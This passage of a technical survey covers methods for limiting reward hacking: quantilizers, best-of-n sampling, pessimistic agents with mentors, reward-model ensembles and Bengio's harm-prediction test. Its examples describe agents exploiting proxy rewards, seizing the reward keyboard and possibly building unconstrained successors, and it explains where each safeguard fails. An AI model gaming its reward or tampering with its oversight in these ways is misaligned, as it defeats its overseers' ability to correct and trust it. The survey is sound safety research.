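*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it could solve within 256 attempts became unsolvable. When training concentrated on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. On this account, the effect Yue and colleagues measured came partly from training too long on problems the model could already solve.

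*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build new abilities out of old ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training on simpler problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. Whether that is a new ability or a sharper version of an old one is partly a matter of definition. As Yue and colleagues point out, even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts, so which problems the base model can solve depends on how many attempts are counted.

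Researchers still disagree about whether RL gives models new abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that in arithmetic, training changes the model's outputs but not its internal representations of errors. Yue's and Yang's measurements are weak evidence about the largest systems of late 2026, because they come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and because Yue and colleagues expected that more training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might let models exceed the ceiling.

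A ceiling on abilities would guarantee little safety anyway. In the five-action table, the base policy already takes D occasionally, so an agent that takes D every time has learned no new ability and stays below the ceiling.

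## Sampling from the better actions of a trusted policy

Under a KL penalty, an agent can make any of the base policy's actions arbitrarily common if the proxy reward is high enough. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed directly limiting how much more common an action can become. Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the base policy's actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer whose base policy is human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The reward steers it towards effective actions, and the base policy steers it away from bizarre ones.

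The algorithm has three steps:

1. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base-policy probabilities add up to $q$. If the last action would exceed $q$, keep only part of its probability.
3. Divide the kept probabilities by $q$, so that they sum to 1, and sample an action.

With $q = 0.1$ in the five-action table, D, the reward hack, ranks highest and contributes 0.001 of probability. E ranks next but contributes nothing, because the base policy never takes it. C contributes 0.099, which brings the total to 0.1. The agent therefore picks C with probability 0.99 and D with probability 0.01, for an expected true value of $0.99 \times 3 + 0.01 \times (-30) = 2.67$.

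| Fraction q | Share of D | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 0.1% | 1.50 | 1.467 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.03 | 2.67 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 6.00 | −30 |

Here $q = 0.1$ does at least as well as any other $q$, and its score of 2.67 is well above the 1.53 that the best KL penalty achieved. But 0.1 is exactly the combined probability of C and D, which a real designer wouldn't know. If $q$ is below about 0.02, the quantilizer does worse than copying the trusted policy, even though its proxy reward keeps rising as $q$ shrinks.

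A language model or a robot has too many possible actions to list, so a designer can draw 1,000 actions from the base policy, rank them, and pick one of the best 100 at random.

### Why harm grows by at most 1/q

Step 3 divides by $q$, so if $b(a)$ is the base policy's probability of an action and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's, then $Q(a) \le b(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that the action does. Then

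$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is at most 10 times the base policy's for $q = 0.1$ and at most 100 times for $q = 0.01$, even if the designer knows nothing about $c$. In the table, D's hidden harm is 36, the gap between its proxy reward and its true value. Copying the base policy causes 0.036 of hidden harm on average, and the 0.1-quantilizer causes 0.36, which is exactly the tenfold increase that the limit allows.

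Taylor also proved that a designer who doesn't know which actions are harmful can't do better than the quantilizer. If the limit must hold for every possible $c$, no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely, because all the harm might come from that action. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under that cap by raising the best-scoring actions to it until the probability runs out. The 5% floor gets 3 from the table, more than 2.67, only because the rare action there happens to be the harmful one. The quantilizer never takes E, the good untried action. E might have been the disaster, so giving it any probability would remove the limit on the harm.

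The cap also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found with KL penalties. In the heavy-tailed example, an agent could raise the probability of an enormous error from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$ while barely increasing the KL divergence, but a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it only to $10^{-17}$.

An older proposal, satisficing, has the agent accept any action that meets a minimum score. One objection is that such an agent might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would certainly meet the minimum. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will hardly ever hand its decisions to a maximiser if its base policy hardly ever does.

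*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple. It then raises the harder problem of where to get a trusted distribution. If a person causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause one every 100,000, and a busy agent could make that many decisions in a day. If a learned imitation of the person wrongly gives a disastrous action a probability of 1%, the quantilizer could choose that action up to 10% of the time.

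### Plans with several steps

The factor of $1/q$ applies to each choice, so it compounds when the agent quantilizes repeatedly. Suppose an agent maintains a server in three steps. At each step the base policy takes a shortcut 10% of the time, and the shortcut has the highest proxy reward because it is quick. Each shortcut is harmless alone, but all three together erase the only copy of the data. The base policy loses the data once in 1,000 runs. An agent that quantilizes each step at $q = 0.1$ takes every shortcut and loses the data every time, $10^3 = 1{,}000$ times as often as the base policy.

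If the agent instead draws whole plans from the base policy and picks one from the best tenth, the original bound applies to the whole plan, so the agent loses the data in at most 1% of runs.

Quantilizing whole plans performs much worse than quantilizing each step, though. In a task with 100 independent steps, suppose the quality of the base policy's choice at each step follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best tenth of choices average about 1.75 above the mean, so quantilizing every step gains about 175 in total. The total quality of a run has a standard deviation of only 10, so quantilizing whole runs gains about 17.5. A designer could quantilize each step and still hold the overall factor to 10, but $q$ would have to be about 0.977, and the agent would discard only the worst 2% of choices at each step.

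Stepwise quantilizing is safe enough if the harm of each step depends on that step alone. The expected total harm is then at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy, regardless of the number of steps. Treating the harms as independent in this way is often reasonable, but it can fail. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy does each half the time. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the file as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under the base policy, but a million trades could encode any program up to a million bits long, including a harmful one.

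### When it beats copying and maximising

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the reward. The true value is $U + I$, where $U$ is the proxy reward and $I$ is whatever the proxy leaves out. The demonstrations must be good enough that $I$ averages at least $-k$ under the base policy.

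If the proxy can overrate actions but never underrate them, $I$ is never positive, and the quantilizer's true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

For the table, $k$ is 0.036, so the guarantee at $q = 0.1$ is $3.03 - 0.36 = 2.67$, which is what the agent actually gets. No other strategy has a better guarantee in this case, provided the designer picks the right $q$.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the proxy can also underrate actions. If it can underrate them by up to $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $(1-q)c/q$. With $c = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, it falls by 9, from 2.67 to −6.33. This is because hidden benefits in the demonstrator's lower-scoring 90% of actions might make up for terrible hidden harm in the top 10%. The demonstrations would look fine on average, but the quantilizer would select from the harmful top 10%. MIRI's summary mentions a related result of Taylor's,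 that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only copying the trusted policy has a guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying or maximising, not from anything in between. For instance, if the proxy could overrate an action by at most 2, a maximiser in the table would get a true value of at least $6 - 2 = 4$.

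The right assumption depends on the task. A long autonomous task with far-reaching side effects is closest to the unlimited case, where quantilizing has no guarantee. It suits narrower tasks, where the demonstrations still reflect whatever the designers forgot to put into the reward.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading proxy reward. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and an ordinary RL agent parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the RL agent leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which the RL agent raised by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that the true reward penalised.

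To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked recorded human games by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction, which is quantilizing over whole runs. The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the RL agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was also substantially better than plain imitation, but those with a larger $q$ were not. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave them a guarantee.

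A shortage of data may explain some of this. The top 1% of the recordings is about 38 runs for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball, and four games are too few for a network to learn much about pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong. The one clear win over imitation also came at a value of $q$ outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in the methods section.

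An earlier experiment, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. A standard Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent saw about the same reward but earned a much higher true reward, with much more variation between runs. That variation would be expected from random choice, since an agent that picks evenly among the high-reward tiles picks the corrupt one half the time with one goal tile and a fifth of the time with four.

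### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers routinely use a close relative, best-of-$n$ sampling. This method, which Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimisation, is the sampled quantilizer described above with $n$ draws and only the top-scoring one kept. Each draw has probability $b(a)$ of being $a$, so best-of-$n$ makes no response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under $b$.

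On the five-action table, $n = 10$ yields a true value of about 2.32. This is lower than the 2.67 for the quantilizer with the same cap, because ten draws contain neither C nor D about 35% of the time, and the agent must then take B or A. With $n = 100$, the true value is about −0.14.

Developers tend to set $n$ by how much computing power they can spare, so more computing power also loosens the safety limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's own responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can guarantee that its shortfall relative to a good policy shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$ does. With the ideal $n$, the shortfall that best-of-$n$ can guarantee is in general only proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and its worst-case shortfall grows if $n$ is raised further. For $\varepsilon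 = 0.001$, ignoring constants, the guarantee with the ideal $n$ is a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the better rate. It samples from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty,

$$\pi(y) = b(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \tau}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The program draws $n$ responses to estimate $\tau$. It then goes through responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one it accepts. No response becomes more than roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. Drawing more responses makes the sampling more accurate but doesn't loosen this cap.

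Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 responses per question from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. On school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, best-of-$n$ lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model. The pessimistic method avoided this loss but brought no clear improvement, since its change of +0.9% was within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, both methods gained 12% to 13%. Many of the other differences were also not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the pessimistic method because its results used the best $\beta$ for each case.

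Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this approach too conservative, although Block is an author of both papers. Their complaint is that it penalises all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. On an unfamiliar response the prediction is poor, and they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. In the table, both accuracies are percentages, and "caution" means this penalty:

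| Task and selection rule | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| School mathematics, reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard, reward model with caution | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| BigBench-Hard, caution alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on school mathematics. On the unrelated puzzles of BigBench-Hard, the best rule was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical-looking response. Caution has no cap like $1/q$. If a bad response produces familiar features, the penalty won't catch it, and a larger $n$ makes such a response more likely to appear.

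A simpler remedy is to measure how large $n$ should be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune, a procedure that searches for the best sampling strength. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* why the best $n$ depends on so few responses. If $u$ is a response's rank by score among the base model's responses, from 0 to 1, best-of-$n$ selects rank $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. For $n = 64$, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1%. More sampling can therefore reduce true quality only if quality falls somewhere as the score rises, and for large $n$ only the quality of the highest-scoring responses matters.

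Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the responses that the reward model ranked in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With three of those reward models, even drawing a second response made the results worse. The researchers used half of the data to choose a limit on $n$ and the other half to test it. In the six bad cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always using 32.

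Such a test needs known correct answers, and it can't reveal faults too rare to appear in the sample. D would appear in only about 3% of batches of 32. A developer who saw no problem at $n = 32$ and then moved to $n = 1{,}000$ would get D more often than not.

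## Planning for the worst plausible case

Unlike a quantilizer, which can only take actions that its base policy might take, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can in principle take any action, provided that the plan behind it does well under every plausible world-model. Their safety theorem covers even disasters that the designers never described.

### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinitely long, and a prior probability for each. After every step it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the latest observation and reward well become more probable. It then chooses a policy as follows:

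1. Rank the world-models by their current probability.
2. Starting from the top, keep models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share $\beta$.
3. For every possible policy, work out the expected discounted reward under each kept model, and note the lowest.
4. Follow the policy whose lowest figure is highest.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ for the kept models and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

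$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar plan is worth 0.6 under all of them, and a new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0, respectively. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages the values weighted by probability, gets 0.87 for the new plan, and adopts it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models and also adopts the new plan, since its worst value is 0.8. With $\beta = 0.98$, it keeps all three models, so the new plan's worst value is 0 and it stays with the familiar plan. Once a model is in the kept set, its probability no longer matters, so a model with a probability of only 3% can determine which plan the agent chooses.

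### Why it needs a mentor

Early on, the agent knows so little that almost any action might ruin it under some plausible model. Every policy then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. It also can't learn which actions are safe by trying them, because it won't try an action until it has evidence that the action is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand a decision to a mentor, who supplies both a safe action and new evidence.

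To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model at random, according to the current probabilities, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It computes $X$, the value of acting like that mentor in that world, and compares it with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It defers if

$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0,$$

where $Z$ is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. With $X = 0.8$ and $Y = 0.5$, the agent defers if $Z$ is below 0.3, which has a probability of 15%. The agent asks more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

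Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the chance of deferring goes to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. It also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive number, so that the agent learns not to expect zero. These results hold in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up.

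The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose heads brings a reward of 1, tails brings ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. However close $\beta$ is to 1, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that something similar should happen with human mentors, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make at least 99% certain.

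### Harms that nobody defined

The safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent sending a command that erases a company's only backup. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of it in which the reward drops to zero forever once $E$ happens. Until then, both models make identical predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If the kept set includes $\mu_E$, any action that triggers $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else, or defer if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

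Misleading observations could push the probability of $\mu$ down, and that of $\mu_E$ with it, until $\mu_E$ drops out of the kept set. Cohen and Hutter limit the chance of this, and so the chance that the agent itself is ever the first to cause $E$, to

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. If that is one in a million, $\beta = 99.999999\%$ limits the risk to 1%, while $\beta = 99\%$ gives no guarantee at all.

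Nobody has to tell the agent about $E$. Its list contains a pessimistic copy of the true model for every event that a program of limited complexity can detect, so the same argument applies to each event. These events include disasters that people would recognise only years later. Choosing $\beta$ is difficult because a harm that takes a longer program to detect generally has a smaller $w(\mu_E)$ and needs a $\beta$ closer to 1. Designers can't calculate the required $\beta$ for a harm they haven't thought of, so they have to guess how complicated the unknown harms are.

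Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number someone types, and in another, it is how satisfied the operators are. Both models fit the agent's past observations equally well. Seizing the keyboard would bring a lot of reward under the first model and very little under the second, so a pessimistic agent that keeps both will leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this example as motivation and don't claim it proves that pessimism prevents tampering.

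### What the guarantee leaves out

The agent cannot be run in any realistic setting. No program can carry out the procedure exactly if the agent's list contains every computable world-model. If designers restrict the list to models that run within a time limit, a program exists, but it has to examine every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even if each step had only eight possible combinations of action, observation and reward, there would be about $10^{414}$ futures.

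A much shorter list would make the agent practical but could leave out the true model. Suppose an engineer replaces the list with twenty neural networks trained on the same server logs, in which deleting a certain folder was always harmless. All twenty may predict that deleting it today is harmless, so even the worst prediction would give no warning. The theorem requires the list to include both the true model and its pessimistic copy, and nothing ensures that a handful of trained networks includes either.

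The mentor can also set a bad precedent. If the mentor erases a backup once, doing so is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem no longer covers it. The theorem still covers a narrower event, such as erasing a backup for the second time, but detecting that event takes a slightly longer program and so a higher $\beta$. The mentor may also have to take over in a situation that the agent created and the mentor would never have entered alone.

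The theorem applies equally to good events. The list contains a model in which the reward drops to zero after the first cure for some disease, or after the first move like AlphaGo's move 37. It also contains a model in which everything goes wrong at the millionth step, because "the millionth step" is easy to describe. Every action leads to that step, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will hand that step to the mentor.

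### A simpler pessimistic agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result without taking a minimum over models. Its agent maximises ordinary expected value, but it believes that rewards can range from $-L$ to 1, where $L$ is large, while real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough to make the mentor take over.

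The agent also lets a randomly chosen mentor act for short periods, less and less often, to learn what the mentors can do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does about as well as the best mentor, except in a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps so far. This improves on the 2020 result, which covers a single mentor and gives no rate.

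The safety guarantee is also stronger, because it doesn't depend on chance. If the shortest program that detects $E$ is $K$ bits long and $L \ge 2^{K+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the optimising part of the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. The protection can also continue after $E$ first occurs. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum, the optimiser will not cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

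The drawback is more interruptions. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the required $L$, and the proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $L$. Protecting against events that take 30 more bits to describe therefore raises that limit about a billionfold. The actual number of interruptions may be much lower, but nobody has measured it, since this agent is also uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent forgoes harmless novelties and that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor may then be unable to stop.

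### Several reward models

A practical version keeps a few learned reward models in place of the list of world-models. Suppose two of them agree about the ordinary actions in the five-action table but disagree about D, the reward hack, and E, the good action that no one has tried:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
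| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −30 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the average score picks D. A pessimistic agent, which maximises the lowest score, picks C. It avoids D because the two models' scores for D differ, even though both are far too high. If both models rated E at 5, the pessimistic agent would pick E, which no quantilizer or KL-penalised agent could do. But if both rated D at 6, the pessimistic agent would pick D.

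Real reward models often make the same mistakes as each other. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles (groups of reward models) reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles whose members started from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, but some reward hacks still got high scores from every member. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure during training. A language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators improved at first, but its accuracy on school mathematics then fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising.

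Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

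They also limit how much the winner of best-of-$n$ sampling can be overrated on average, if large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. For $n = 1{,}000$ and judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 3.7 for a single judge, 2.8 for ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2 for ten independent judges. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), as more judges with a shared bias are added to an ensemble, it converges on the policy that suits their biased average.

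Disagreement between the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates confident answers by two points, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if confident answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that some outside check on quality is necessary. If that check is noisy, its errors look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two outside checks with independent errors, such as an exact answer key and an unrelated judge, solve this problem.

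### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble contains only a few of the reward models that would fit the human ratings. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for a particularly pessimistic one. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a reward model $r$ to minimise

$$V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + c\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is best-of-$n$ sampling ranked by $r$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, $V_r$ is the average score that $r$ gives a policy's responses, and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons. In each round, the program draws 64 responses to a prompt, finds the one that $r$ rates highest, and lowers its score relative to the reference response. The last term counteracts this where the human comparisons support the high score. The program therefore removes high scores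 that the comparisons don't support, much as CQL lowers the values of actions that look good but don't appear in the data.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarising posts, using language models with 1 billion parameters. A larger model compared each summary with a human-written one. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets:

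| Reward model | RL with a KL penalty | RL without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result of the four. The pessimistic reward model made the penalty unnecessary and even slightly harmful. The policy trained on it without the penalty moved very far from its starting point without getting worse, which is evidence that distance alone is a poor measure of danger.

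On this task, though, PET replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it, since 40.8% and 40.2% are too close to tell apart. PET's advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary RL with a KL penalty.

Their theorem doesn't explain the main result either. It guarantees that best-of-$n$ sampling with the pessimistic model does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover, if the true reward is among the reward models considered. But the RL-trained policy had a KL divergence of 114 from its base policy, compared with only about 3.2 for best-of-64 sampling. PET also can't correct errors in the ratings themselves. If people consistently preferred flattering answers, the last term would preserve the high scores for flattery.

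### Testing an action for plausible harm

Pessimism about reward can make an agent avoid an action merely because its reward might be low. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism only to the probability of harm. Any agent may propose actions, and a separate program rejects those that are too dangerous under at least one plausible theory of the world.

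They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. But the highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be lower than the right member's. Since some theories fit the data better than others, the program admits only the plausible ones to the committee. It ranks the theories by probability and admits each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

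| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 90% | 2% |

In this invented example, $\alpha = 0.1$ includes the first two theories, so the program uses an estimate of 20%. If it rejects any action with an estimate above 10%, it rejects this one. A weighted average of all four theories gives 7.9%, which would allow the action. Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ also includes the fourth theory and raises the estimate to 90%.

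Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest estimate never falls below the true chance of harm for any action at any step. This holds even when the agent's behaviour affects the data it collects. They also prove a bound for independent observations from a fixed source, but it applies only once there is enough data, and they don't prove how much is enough.

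The guarantee requires a very small $\alpha$. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below one in a hundred million, and some very unlikely theories can then block an action. Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a small experiment in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten levers. One of 1,024 hidden patterns determined the payouts, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. With $\alpha$ near zero, the test prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, while with $\alpha$ near 1 it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, the test did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

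Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, an agent using this test can take a good new action, because the test allows any action that no plausible theory predicts will cause harm. But the test needs someone to supply data about harm, and an agent might corrupt those data. The theory that harm counts when it occurs and the theory that harm counts when someone records it make the same predictions until the first time a harm goes unrecorded. A small $\alpha$ keeps both theories under consideration, so the test can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

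### The harm test since 2024

Bengio and colleagues listed six open problems, including excessive caution, the cost of searching for the most alarming theory, and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the harm estimate. A later design addresses some of them. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a single trained network $Q$ estimates the probability of a harmful event $H$ if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer when

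$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})$$

reaches a threshold, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Comparing the two cases means that the system doesn't withhold answers because of dangers that exist anyway. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as a rise from 1% to about 9%.

In the new test, the network approximates a weighted average over all theories instead of using the most alarming one. In the example above, the figure would be roughly 7.9% instead of 20%. Designers allow for errors by setting a cautious threshold. This test is easier to compute and blocks fewer harmless actions, but it lacks the original test's protection for cases where a minority theory is right.

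Most of the 2026 paper concerns whether the network itself can be trusted. Training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, so the network has no direct incentive to steer events. By the main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

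Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a serious disaster would require many coordinated misjudgements. For example, they suppose a mental-health chatbot can do mass harm only if the network misjudges 10,000 separate messages. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The reward-model results are a good reason not to assume it, because a single blind spot could produce all 10,000 errors. The theorem also excludes honest mistakes caused by missing data. Nobody can compute $C$ or $R$ in practice, and red-teaming can refute a claim that $R$ is small but can't confirm it.

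Limiting the risk of each answer also doesn't limit the total risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, the probability of harm would rise from one in 10,000 to about 1.5%, even though every answer was under the limit of 0.1. The paper suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leaves the details to future work.

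## Imitating a trusted person and asking when unsure

A designer who can't describe harm well enough to predict it can more easily require the agent to stay close to what a trusted person would do. KL penalties don't guarantee this, because they measure distance from the base policy, which is usually only a learned imitation of the person. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can stay very close to the imitation and still be infinitely far from the person.

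KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, as ordinary distance does. If two villages are each within a kilometre of the same church, they are within two kilometres of each other. But suppose a trusted person never erases a backup, the imitation erases it 1% of the time, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitation. The agent's divergence from the imitation is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitation is $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$ nats. The agent's divergence from the person is nevertheless infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person never does.

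Ordinary training tends to leave such errors in place. It penalises an imitation heavily for treating something the person does as nearly impossible, but assigning a 1% chance to something the person never does adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss. An optimiser allowed to diverge from the imitation by 4.6 nats can then turn that 1% chance into a certainty.

### Why a careful imitator keeps some doubt

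Data can remove most of the doubt about what the person would do in familiar situations. If the person has had 10,000 chances to erase the backup and has never done so, a good imitator will give erasing it a very low probability. In a new situation, the imitator has no such record. Cohen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently open-minded imitator must then give simple behaviour a non-negligible probability, including behaviour that would horrify the person.

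Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every program that might describe the person's behaviour and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of the programs that predict the person's actions well. The proof uses programs that change their predictions when something new happens:

1. Take an event $E$ that has never happened and a policy $\pi^*$ that earns almost the highest possible reward.
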